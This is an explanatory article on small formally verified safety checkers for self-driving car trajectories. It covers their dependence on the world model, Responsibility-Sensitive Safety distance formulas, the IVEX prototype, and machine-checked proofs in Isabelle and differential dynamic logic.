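# Small verified safety checkers for planned trajectories, and the world model they depend on

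## What is being checked, and what does the check depend on?

A trajectory checker is a small program that accepts or rejects each plan from a vehicle's motion-planning software before the hardware carries it out. It is also called a monitor, guard, shield or safety bag. Engineers add checkers to self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots because the planning software is often too large, or relies too heavily on machine learning, for anyone to prove that it always behaves safely. A checker can be small enough to prove correct, but the proof holds only if the vehicle's internal description of its surroundings is accurate enough. In a self-driving car, that description usually comes from machine learning as well.

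### One driving cycle

A self-driving car runs a loop, typically several times a second. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a typical version in which the car senses, locates itself, interprets the scene, predicts what others will do, plans, checks, acts, and then observes the consequences, which feed into the next round.

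The sensors are cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors. Perception is the software that turns their data into a description of the surroundings, usually with neural networks. That description goes into the world model, the system's account of its surroundings and how they can change.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) divides the world model in two. The local model describes the car's current surroundings, including the road layout, obstructions, traffic signals, and the positions, speeds and apparent intentions of other vehicles and pedestrians. Perception updates it continually as the car drives. The domain model describes how such things can move, including the physics of braking and tyre friction, and human reaction times. Developers may write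 the domain model by hand at design time, but they can also train one. Its values are accurate only under certain conditions, which is one reason developers state an operational design domain, the road types, weather and speeds for which they designed the system (a simple one would be "on a freeway, in daylight").

The planner takes the world model and a destination and produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of timed positions and speeds for the next few seconds. The checker takes that trajectory and a world model, which may or may not be the planner's own. If the checker accepts the trajectory, low-level control software turns it into commands for the actuators (the steering, motor and brakes). If the checker rejects it, the car switches to a fallback trajectory that has already passed the check, such as braking to a stop.

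*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the check as essentially a simulation, in which the guard runs the proposed action forward against the model and looks for problems. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing methods mostly check for collisions, whether the vehicle stays on the drivable surface, and whether it can perform the manoeuvre. A car could therefore pass these checks while circling the same block for an hour.

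### Why checking is the easier job

A car could move in an enormous number of ways over the next five seconds, and the planner has a fraction of a second to find one that is safe, legal, tolerably comfortable and leads towards the destination. The checker receives one finished candidate and compares each timed position along it with the places other objects could occupy at that time. It ignores comfort and progress. In computer science, checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, which takes a minute to verify however long it took to solve. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) bases its whole design on this difference.

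Checking still takes some work because the car cannot predict with certainty what other road users will do. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, conclude that the checking software has to consider all the possibilities. A checker that considers only one forecast needs less computation, but its result depends on that forecast being close enough to what happens.

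Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof where possible, that a program or design meets a stated specification. A planner that is a large neural network usually can't be verified this way because it has no formal specification. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that, even with a specification, formal methods could handle networks with few dimensions but none on the scale that autonomous vehicles use. Verifying ordinary code also takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose verification took about 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

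Testing also cannot replace proof at the levels of safety that people expect from aircraft and may come to expect from driverless cars. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failure, the odds that it will run for the same number again are only about even. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a claim of one critical failure in a billion hours therefore needs about a billion hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. Jackson and colleagues note that changing the code invalidates the statistics gathered so far.

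The checker only has to establish that the planned trajectory is acceptable in the car's current situation, so nobody has to show that the planner is right in every situation. Only the checker's own code needs a proof for all inputs, and developers can retrain or replace the planner without changing that proof.

*Mosaic* (2026), a research framework that combines rule-based and learned planners, separates checking from planning by disabling the planners' own emergency checks and using one shared verifier for all of them. If a candidate trajectory fails, the framework discards it and tries the next best. Any planner can be added as long as the verifier's assumptions are adequate. One of these assumptions is a very small domain model in which all other road users keep their current velocity. A car ahead that brakes hard violates this assumption, and even a proof of the verifier's code would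 not cover that case.

The trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a safety guarantee to hold. Putting a checker behind the planner takes the planner out of the trusted base, provided that no planner output can override or disable the checker. The checker, the computer that runs it, and the brakes stay in the trusted base. So does perception, if the checker uses its output.

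### The guarantee, in two steps

Write T for the proposed trajectory, M for the world model and W for the world. The claim that a checked vehicle is safe then rests on two statements:

1. If the checker accepts T given M, then T is safe in M.
2. If T is safe in M, then T is safe in W.

"Safe in M" means, roughly, that a car following T hits nothing in the local model as long as the objects there stay within the domain model's limits. The next section gives the distances and formulas.

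The claim is that any trajectory T that the checker accepts is safe in the world model M. It relates a program, the checker, to a mathematical definition of safety, and does not refer to the real world. It has to hold for every T and every M, even absurd ones, and formal verification can prove this kind of claim.

The step from M to W is different in kind, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of a street to use in place of W. Engineers have to argue for it from tests, knowledge of the sensors, physical measurements and limits on where the vehicle may drive. These arguments belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Jackson and colleagues describe the safety case as a chain in which every link needs its own justification. Some links can be proved, while those about the environment and physical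 devices need expert judgement.

A verified checker therefore gives only a conditional guarantee: an accepted trajectory is safe if the world model is accurate enough. The model doesn't have to be exact. Jha and colleagues call a model safely approximate if every action shown to be safe using the model M is also safe in the real world W, even if some actions that are safe in W can't be shown to be safe using M. A model that makes every pedestrian slightly too wide can qualify, because it restricts the car's movement without endangering anyone. Unsafe model errors are differences between M and W that lead the checker to accept a trajectory it would reject if M matched W.

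Neither statement implies that a rejected trajectory was dangerous. A checker that rejected every trajectory would satisfy the first statement, and this would be easy to prove. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about monitors that never let the vehicle move. A proof of safety therefore doesn't show whether the car is useful, and designers have to establish that separately.

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stopped van whose back is 50 metres ahead in the same lane. The planner proposes to hold that speed for the next four seconds, which would take the car 60 metres. If the van is in the local model, the checker finds that the car would reach it after about 3.3 seconds and rejects the trajectory. The fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 22.5 metres, well short of the van.

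Suppose instead that perception has missed the van, perhaps because it is white against a bright sky or because the tracking software has filtered it out as a reflection. M then contains an empty lane. The checker steps along the same trajectory, finds no overlap with anything, and accepts it. The code has run as the proof requires and correctly reports that the trajectory is safe in M, but the car is on course to hit the van.

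More cycles do not help by themselves. At ten cycles a second, the checker will accept about eighteen more similar plans before the gap falls below 22.5 metres. If perception detects the van only after that, the checker will correctly reject the next plan, but the fallback will no longer have enough room to work.

An error in the domain model can cause the same kind of accident even when the van is in plain view. Suppose the local model is perfect and the planner proposes braking at 5 metres per second squared from 50 metres away. The checker accepts the plan because, according to the domain model, the car will stop 27.5 metres short of the van. On packed snow, however, the tyres might provide a deceleration of only 2 metres per second squared. The car would then need about 56 metres to stop, and would hit the van at about 5 metres per second.

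Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model." In operating records, a fault in the model would look like a fault in the checker. Salako and Muhammad give a made-up extract from a log that records whether a monitor allowed a plan or intervened, and what an analyst later decided it should have done. In one entry, the car is travelling at 14.5 metres per second and closing at 7.3 on an object 20.9 metres away. The monitor allows the plan, and the analyst decides that it should have intervened. The log alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Such entries can still occur if someone has proved the checker's code against the right definition of safety and the computer ran that code faithfully, but then the unsafe acceptance has to come from the model.

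### Where the pattern came from

Simple devices were supervising complex ones well before work began on self-driving taxis. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777. Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, and a secondary controller, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that design.

The Simplex architecture generalized this arrangement. A high-performance controller, which may be impossible to verify, runs in parallel with a carefully developed conservative one. The designers define a region of safe states and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the conservative controller can always keep the system safe. When the system reaches the edge of the recovery region, the conservative controller takes over. A trajectory checker applies similar reasoning to a plan before the vehicle moves.

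For road vehicles, the usual reference is Koopman and Wagner (2016), *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. They doubted that anyone could soon certify high-level autonomy algorithms, and proposed separating the most complex functions from simpler safety functions, so that existing software-safety methods would be enough for the simpler ones. They called this a monitor/actuator pair, where the "actuator" in their slides is the machine-learning software. Engineers now more often call the two parts the doer and the checker. The doer usually works but might sometimes be unsafe, and the checker has to catch it when it is. The idea had been used earlier on unmanned vehicles. Their slides include an image, cleared for release in October 2009, of a vehicle called APD, which they describe as the first unmanned vehicle to use their "Safety Monitor".

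A traditional control system, such as an aircraft's, reads its state more or less directly from its instruments, so designers can largely take the safety controller's inputs for granted, and the hard part is control. Jackson and colleagues argue that in a self-driving car, perception is more complicated and error-prone than control. A Simplex-style design used in a car protects control, which needs less protection, and leaves the neural networks used for perception in the trusted base.

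Jha and colleagues responded by dividing the assurance of an autonomous system along that line into two questions, one about perception and one about action: how good is the system's model of the world, and how safe are its chosen actions, given that model? They regard the question about action as largely answerable, because conventional software can check a plan regardless of how it was produced, and engineers know how to assure conventional software. The safety argument then depends mainly on how good the model is. The two statements about T, M and W follow the same division.

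The division also affects which model the checker should use. Jha and colleagues distinguish independent monitors, which have their own sensing and make little use of the plan, from integrated ones, which evaluate the plan several time steps ahead. An independent monitor can cause harm because it doesn't take the plan into account. For example, if the planner steers away from a cyclist to leave more room, a separate lane-keeping function might steer the car back towards the cyclist. Jha and colleagues therefore prefer an integrated monitor for overall assurance, using either the planner's own model or a second one built with much the same sensors and software. However, the planner and the checker then tend to make the same mistakes, so a van missing from the planner's model is likely to be missing from the checker's as well.

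## What does a checker calculate?

To prove that accepted trajectories are safe in the world model, researchers need a definition of "safe" that a program can evaluate. Many take it from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules written as formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, describes RSS as widely adopted.

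RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Nobody could drive while preparing for everything other people might do, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about each other. RSS turns those assumptions into numbers, such as the hardest braking a driver has to expect from the car ahead.

### The following distance

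Suppose that two cars are travelling in the same lane and the front one brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond. In the worst case it is speeding up during that moment, and then it brakes only gently. The smallest gap that still avoids a collision is

```
d_min = v_r*rho + a*rho^2/2 + (v_r + a*rho)^2/(2*b_min) - v_f^2/(2*b_max)
```

or zero if this comes out negative, as it can when the front car is much faster.

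| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| `v_r` | speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| `v_f` | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| `rho` | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| `a` | the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| `b_min` | the least braking the rear car must then apply | 4 m/s² |
| `b_max` | the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |

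With these values (20 m/s is 72 km/h), the rear car covers `v_r*rho`, or 10 m, before it responds, plus `a*rho^2/2`, or 0.4 m, if it is accelerating. By then it is travelling at 21.5 m/s, and gentle braking from that speed takes `(v_r + a*rho)^2/(2*b_min)`, or 57.8 m. The front car travels `v_f^2/(2*b_max)`, or 25 m, before it stops, and the formula subtracts this distance because the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The required gap is about 43.2 m.

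A checker with these settings accepts a plan to keep following at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m. In the worst case, the rear car stops 1.8 m behind the front one. The checker rejects the same plan with a gap of 40 m, because in the worst case the rear car would hit the stationary front car at about 5 m/s. Usually the front car doesn't brake hard, and then a gap of 40 m does no harm.

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also have to show that the cars can't touch earlier. They assume that the front car brakes harder than the rear one (`b_max` is larger than `b_min`). After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The argument fails if the rear car brakes harder, because the cars can then collide while both are moving,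 even if the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff cover that case with a machine-checked proof in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*.

The two braking values matter most. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², the required gap would be 14.3 m, so about 29 of the 43.2 metres come from assuming that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². Setting `b_max` to 12 raises the gap in the example to 51.5 m. With an infinite `b_max`, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the gap would be 68.2 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because a low `b_max` leaves the car unprotected against harder braking and a high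 one makes normal traffic impossible.

Intel suggests starting with braking values of 4 and 8 m/s², based on a rule of thumb from German driving schools, and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s². It suggests a response time of one second for the automated car and two seconds for everyone else. At 20 m/s, those settings require a gap of 65.8 m. Intel calculates that in a city at 50 km/h, with a two-second response time, allowing for an acceleration of about 4 m/s² doubles the gap from 40 m to about 80 m. The usual German advice for that speed is 25 m. Other drivers would keep pulling into an 80 m gap, and the car would have to keep dropping back.

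### What the car must do when it is too close

A car can end up too close to the one ahead without having caused it, for example because the one ahead slows down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such a situation dangerous and prescribe a "proper response" to it. For `rho` seconds the rear car may accelerate at no more than `a`. After that it must brake at `b_min` or harder until the gap is large enough again. A stationary car must not set off while the gap is too small.

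They prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than `b_max`. The gap must fall below `d_min` before any collision. At that moment, there is just enough room left for the proper response, which ends with the gap restored or the car stopped. The same reasoning then applies to the next dangerous situation.

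*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the framework's logic, describes each RSS rule as a condition paired with a response. The program can check the condition immediately, and if it holds, the response will keep the car safe from then on. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

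### Sideways gaps, junctions and hidden road users

The sideways rule has the same structure. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct their course, and it requires a small gap to remain between them. Intel had to choose values that would let cars pass each other in adjacent lanes. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane has half a metre to spare on each side. With a response time of 2 s, a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², the car drifts exactly half a metre before its sideways movement stops.

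A situation is dangerous only if the forward and sideways gaps are both too small. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) keeps this definition. Two cars side by side on a motorway have no forward gap, so if one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting. Cars in single file have no sideways gap, so the rear one must brake if the forward gap becomes too small. If two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the required gap is the sum of the distances they need to respond and stop.

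At a junction, the car with priority may drive on if the other car can still stop before entering. But if another car is already stuck in the junction, the car with priority must brake for it when there is enough room, even on a green light.

RSS uses separate parameter values for pedestrians. A person standing in a residential street who accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, then brakes at the same rate, could move half a metre, so an approaching car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around them. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may assume that they will stay on the pavement. If they step out when the car is already too close to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible.

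The car must also allow for road users it can't see, within limits. On a motorway, the car ahead might be hiding a stationary one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 45 m to stop, even if it brakes at 10 m/s², and note that people commonly follow much more closely than that. RSS therefore lets a car assume that the driver ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front. If that driver hasn't, and swerves at the last moment, the following car may hit the stationary one with nobody clearly responsible under the rules.

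Another rule requires a car to avoid a collision that someone else is about to cause, if it can do so without causing another. Intel's library leaves this rule out. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* explains that the software has no map of free road space and can't tell whether a swerve would take the car off the road. The library also doesn't require a car with priority at a junction to brake for a driver who ignores that priority. A checker "based on RSS" may therefore cover less than the original paper does.

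### Never causing a collision

A car surrounded by others can't prevent one of them from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise only that a car following their rules will never cause an accident. They also prove that if all road users followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

This difference came up in the discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, an essay that proposes restricting a learned driver with provable RSS code. The essay originally said that, if everyone followed the rules, the cars would "have" accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic replied that real pedestrians don't follow RSS and that a road might be more slippery than the system estimates. The critic later added that neither of them cared about responsibility for its own sake, and that a car could obey RSS while driving recklessly among pedestrians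 if its assumptions about them were wrong. The author then changed "have" to "cause". He or she also answered that no way of driving rules out every mistake by others, and that the RSS paper does demand caution in residential streets.

The author is right that no rule for one car can promise more than this. But the number of people hurt depends on how often road users break the assumptions. Researchers have to measure that from traffic data, because the assumptions are premises of the proof.

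### The checking loop

RSS as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define it applies to the present moment, and Intel's library works that way too. It compares the car with each object nearby and returns limits on how the car may move. A trajectory checker applies the same comparison to every point of the plan:

```
check(plan, objects):
    for each point p in plan:              # a time, position and speed
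        for each object o in objects:
            f = forecast(o, p.time)        # where o will be, and its speed
            if f is ahead of p and the sideways gap is too small:
                required = p.speed*rho + a*rho^2/2
                           + (p.speed + a*rho)^2/(2*b_min)
                           - f.speed^2/(2*b_max)
                if gap(p, f) < max(0, required) and braking(p) < b_min:
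                    return REJECT
    return ACCEPT
```

This version covers only objects ahead moving in the same direction. A full checker would also use the corresponding formulas for oncoming cars, crossing traffic and pedestrians.

Suppose a five-second plan, with a point every tenth of a second, holds 20 m/s, and the front car is forecast to hold its speed too. All fifty points pass if the gap is 45 m, but the plan fails at the first point if the gap is 40 m. Every plan starts from the car's current position, so without the condition on `braking(p)`, the checker would reject every plan for a car that was already too close, including a plan to brake. The condition is stricter than RSS, which allows `rho` seconds before braking must start.

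The forecast may be wrong. If the front car brakes a second later, the gap at that moment is still at least `d_min`, and the rear car has room for the proper response. A more cautious checker can replace the single forecast with all the positions the object could reach, a method researchers call set-based prediction.

The loop handles each object separately. Each object limits the car's acceleration, and meeting the strictest limit satisfies all the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible, and they give an example of a rule that would prevent it. If a car had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one in front. The checker would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation.

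*REDriver* (2024) also evaluates a plan at every time point, but it tries to repair a plan that breaks a rule instead of discarding it. It then checks the control commands, because some values in its rules are known only at that stage.

### Between the points, and before the deadline

A loop that checks only separate points can miss a collision between them. If the points are half a second apart, a crossing car at 15 m/s moves 7.5 m from one point to the next, which is more than the length of most cars. The car could cross the planned path without overlapping it at any point the checker examines.

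More closely spaced points reduce the problem but take more computing time. *Continuous Collision Checking* (Lamiraux, 2019) describes a method for robots that combines the distance between two bodies with an upper limit on their relative speed. If they are 12 m apart and can't approach each other at more than 30 m/s, they can't touch for 0.4 seconds, so the program can skip ahead by that much. CommonRoad's *Module collision* describes software that instead draws boxes that enclose the vehicle's positions at successive time steps, so the test also covers the space in between.

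The checker also has to finish before the car needs its next command, and the car has to treat an unfinished check as a rejection. Fifty points and thirty objects require 1,500 comparisons in each cycle. `rho` has to include every delay, including the time for sensing, waiting for the next check and applying the brakes. Increasing `rho` from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds raises the required gap in the example from 43.2 to 46.9 metres, so the checker would reject the plan with the 45-metre gap.

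### The IVEX prototype

*Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving* (Dinh, Romano and colleagues, 2021) describes a trajectory checker built at the company IVEX and timed on the Infineon Aurix TC397B, a microcontroller for cars. Its rules come from RSS, with some additions by the company. Engineers write the rules in a formal language, and a solver searches for situations where the rules conflict, such as when one requires a move left and another a move right. Once no conflicts remain, the solver generates the checker's central code.

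For each point of the plan, the checker calculates the worst-case position and speed of every object from assumed limits on speed, acceleration and braking. It then lists any rules the plan breaks at that point. Other components weigh the risks and choose a trajectory, or an emergency manoeuvre if no candidate is safe enough.

Worst-case prediction over several seconds finds a possible violation in almost any plan to follow another car. In the 45-metre example, if the front car starts braking immediately, the plan to hold 20 m/s breaks the distance rule within a tenth of a second. The IVEX checker therefore also reports how soon a violation could happen, and one that is far off in time need not lead to any action.

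Dinh and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which another car overtakes the automated car on the right and cuts in. Early on, the checker calculates that a violation is possible in 2.5 seconds, and no action is needed. Just before the other car cuts in, that time has fallen to 1.1 seconds. Shortly afterwards, the checker calculates that the automated car must brake at 3.64 m/s² or more, and 0.7 seconds later at 5.08 m/s² or more. The automated car does not respond to any of these results, and it avoids a crash only because the other car speeds up.

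The researchers ran 24 scenarios based on those of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme. The scenarios included cut-ins, sudden stops, a traffic jam with 30 other vehicles, and a car that swerves away to reveal a stationary one. All took place on a straight four-lane road in the Carla driving simulator, which sent the checker exact positions every 100 milliseconds, so there were no perception errors.

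With 30 obstacles, the checker took about 15 milliseconds for a one-second trajectory, about 20 for a two-second one and less than 40 for a five-second one. The time grew in proportion to the number of obstacles. Checking ten five-second trajectories against five obstacles also took less than 40 milliseconds, although the researchers had to check the same trajectory ten times because the simulator supplied only one. These figures exclude the time for sending and decoding messages. They are measured times, but guaranteeing a hard deadline requires a limit on the longest time the program could take. The central code is a decision tree of known maximum depth, which helps in establishing that limit.

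The results are good evidence that a small automotive chip can run such a check within a tenth of a second. They are weaker evidence of how well the check separates safe plans from unsafe ones, because Dinh and colleagues describe two of the 24 scenarios in detail and give no overall count of missed dangers or false alarms.

### Harms that the distance rules don't cover

A plan can pass every distance check and still be bad driving. RSS lets a car brake for no reason, as long as it brakes no harder than `b_max`, and makes the car behind responsible for keeping clear. The loop also returns the same rejection whether the car might touch a slow-moving van or hit a cyclist at high speed.

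Blocking the road is another harm of this kind. On 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped across a road in Austin, Texas, and temporarily kept emergency crews from reaching a mass shooting. A police officer had to move it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). Texas has since introduced rules requiring operators to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In July, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had found a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers, according to Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026).

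A distance check would not have flagged the car in Austin, since a stationary car isn't closing on anything. The fallback can cause this kind of obstruction, because a car that rejects a plan and brakes may stop in front of an ambulance. Developers could add a rule about giving way to emergency vehicles, much as IVEX added its own rules to RSS. The local model would then have to include flashing lights, sirens and hand signals from police officers, and the rule would have to state when the car may cross a solid line or mount a kerb to get out of the way.

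## How is the checker itself proved correct?

To prove a checker correct, researchers have to show that every trajectory it accepts is safe in the world model. They have to define "safe" formally, prove that the checker's rule implies it, and prove that the program computes the rule correctly despite rounding. The compiler then has to turn the program into machine code without changing what it does, and the machine code has to finish on time. A mistake at any step can let a dangerous plan through, and most published proofs cover only some of these steps.

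### Why comparing stopping points isn't enough

The following-distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety compares only the places where two cars would stop, which isn't enough if the car behind brakes harder. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 32 m behind a heavy lorry travelling at 10 m/s, and both start braking at the same moment. The car brakes at 8 m/s², but the lorry has worn brakes and slows at only 2 m/s². The car needs 56.25 m to stop. The lorry travels another 25 m, so it stops 57 m from where the car began braking. A checker that compared only the stopping points would accept the situation, because the car would stop 0.75 m behind the lorry.

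The cars collide anyway. After `t` seconds, while both are still moving, the gap in metres is

```
gap(t) = 32 - 20*t + 3*t^2
```

and it reaches zero after 2.67 seconds, when the car is travelling at 8.7 m/s and the lorry at 4.7 m/s. The car begins 20 m/s faster than the lorry, and the difference shrinks by 6 m/s every second. Closing it takes `20^2/(2*6)`, or 33.3 m, which is more than the gap.

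Tests could easily miss this mistake because, at these speeds and braking rates, the stopping-point comparison gives the wrong answer only for gaps between 31.25 and 33.3 m. It correctly rejects a gap of 31 m and accepts one of 34 m. A proof has to cover every gap, so it can't be completed until someone has dealt with that range.

### A traffic rule as a theorem

Rizaldi and colleagues wrote their safe-distance checker in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People write definitions and proofs in it, and it checks every step. The researchers started from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes hard. The convention doesn't specify the distance.

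The proof models each vehicle as braking at a constant rate until it stops, then standing still. The standstill has to be specified separately because the position equation for constant braking is a parabola, and a car that followed it would start reversing as soon as it stopped. A collision is any moment when the front of the following car and the back of the leading car are at the same position.

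A program can't try every future moment in turn, so the researchers looked for a rule that gives the same answer from the starting values alone. They divided the possibilities according to where the follower would stop:

- If it stops short of the leader's present position, there is no collision.
- If it stops at or beyond the leader's stopping point, there must be one.
- If it stops between those two places, there is a collision only if the follower is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner, and the gap is no larger than the closing distance (33.3 m in the example).

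Most of the work went into the last possibility. Its main theorem took about 130 lines of proof, and showing that any such collision happens while both cars are moving took another 80. The researchers had to find the argument themselves, because the formula has seven variables and appeared to be too complex for the automatic procedure they considered. Writing `v` for speed and `b` for braking, with `f` for the follower and `l` for the leader, the finished rule is short:

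```
if gap > v_f^2/(2*b_f):
    accept
else if b_f > b_l and v_f > v_l and v_f/b_f < v_l/b_l:
    accept only if gap > (v_f - v_l)^2/(2*(b_f - b_l))
else:
    accept only if gap > v_f^2/(2*b_f) - v_l^2/(2*b_l)
```

Rizaldi and colleagues proved that the rule accepts a situation if and only if no collision follows. The "if" rules out a checker that is safe only because it rejects everything. They also point out that Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in an earlier proof about adaptive cruise control, used the stopping-point formula to define a safe distance without proving that it prevents collisions. The formula is correct under the assumption they made, that all vehicles brake equally well.

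The new theorem assumes that the following car reacts instantly. If two cars with the same brakes are both travelling at 30 m/s, the rule accepts any gap, even one metre. A real car that took half a second to respond would cover 15 m before it began to brake. Isabelle can't detect this problem, because the theorem is true of the cars the researchers defined. They listed reaction time as future work.

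### From the theorem to a running program

The proved rule uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer rounds them, and near the limit a rounding error can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Rizaldi and colleagues made three programs that avoid this. The first applies the rule using exact fractions. The second checks directly whether the two positions ever coincide, using a root-finding procedure already verified in Isabelle. The third replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain the true value, and accepts only if the rule holds for every value in the intervals. Isabelle's code generator translated all three into the programming language Standard ML.

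Intervals can also represent measurement error. In the lorry example, a gap of 34 m is safe because it is larger than 33.3 m. But if the gap and both speeds might each be wrong by up to 0.125, the gap could be as small as 33.875 m and the closing distance as large as 34.2 m. The interval program then rejects, although the cars may well be safe.

The researchers ran the programs on 3.9 million data points from 45 minutes of recorded traffic on a stretch of US Highway 101 about 640 m long. They took the braking limits from tables of tyre friction (7.84 m/s² for cars, for example).

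| Program | Situations accepted | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | 99.74% | 169 s |
| Root-finding | 99.74% | 1,068 s |
| Intervals, uncertainty of 1/128 | 99.05% | 353 s |
| Intervals, uncertainty of 1/32 | 97.48% | 324 s |
| Intervals, uncertainty of 1/8 | 90.92% | 324 s |

The exact programs had to agree because both are proved correct. The interval results are more informative because they show the effect of measurement error. With an uncertainty of 1/8, the checker could no longer accept about 9% of the situations, almost all of which were safe by the exact rule. The 99.74% figure is weak evidence of how safely people drive on that road, because human drivers don't react instantly.

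With exact fractions, one check took about 43 microseconds on average on an Intel i5 processor. That average is fast enough for a car, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum time. A maximum is harder to establish because Standard ML programs occasionally pause to reclaim memory.

### A planner with a proof

Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles*, used Isabelle for planning as well. Their planner strings together one-second manoeuvres, each of which goes straight, turns left or turns right. For each manoeuvre, a verified program calculates the set of all states the car could reach if it starts at 19.8 to 20.2 m/s and up to 0.2 m from its intended position in each direction. A sequence is safe if none of these sets touches an obstacle or the edge of the road, and each manoeuvre ends within the range of states from which the next one may start.

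The planner runs a simple search over sequences of up to ten manoeuvres. A verified test decides whether a sequence meets the goal, so even here the guarantee depends on a check rather than on the search. In one example, the car has to get around a stationary obstacle 16 m long, and the planner returns the sequence left, right, straight, right, straight.

The planner works with sets of possible positions, so Rizaldi and colleagues define "not in the obstacle" to mean that the set and the obstacle don't overlap at all. Another natural reading is that the set doesn't lie entirely inside the obstacle, but then a set that was half inside would pass, and the car might crash. A proof using that reading would also have succeeded, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that the car avoids the obstacle.

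Calculating how a car turns involves sines and cosines, so the researchers also proved limits on the error in computing those. The verified program exchanges numbers with MATLAB, a commercial engineering package that helps design the steering and acceleration for each manoeuvre. The researchers also verified the conversion between MATLAB's numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and Isabelle's, which can have any number.

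They conclude that the planner's correctness depends only on the models of the vehicle and its environment. This is slightly too strong, because they also say that users must trust Isabelle's code generator, and they assume that the hardware can carry out the planned control. They present the example as evidence that the verified code can run, and leave for later testing on a wider range of traffic.

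### A logic for programs that control motion

Isabelle is a general-purpose tool, so Rizaldi and colleagues had to define braking and collisions from scratch. Differential dynamic logic is designed for this kind of problem. Its programs combine ordinary instructions, such as assignments and tests, with differential equations that describe how things move in the time between instructions. KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for this logic.

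Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, give a small example, a robot driving down a corridor towards an obstacle. The distance to the obstacle is `d`, the top speed is `V`, and `T` is the longest time that can pass between two decisions. In plain words, the program is:

```
repeat any number of times:
    either  test that d >= T*V, then set v to any value from 0 to V
    or      set v to 0
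    set the timer t to 0
    let d shrink at rate v and t grow at rate 1, for as long as t <= T
```

The theorem is then

```
d >= 0 and V >= 0 and T >= 0  ->  [program] d >= 0
```

where the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". If the robot starts with the obstacle ahead of it, it never drives through the obstacle, however many times the loop repeats. Angle brackets in place of the square ones would mean "after at least one possible run", which is useful for proving that a robot can reach its destination.

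The proof is useful for a checker because the words "any value" stand for the output of whatever software chooses the speed. The theorem therefore holds for all such software, including neural networks.

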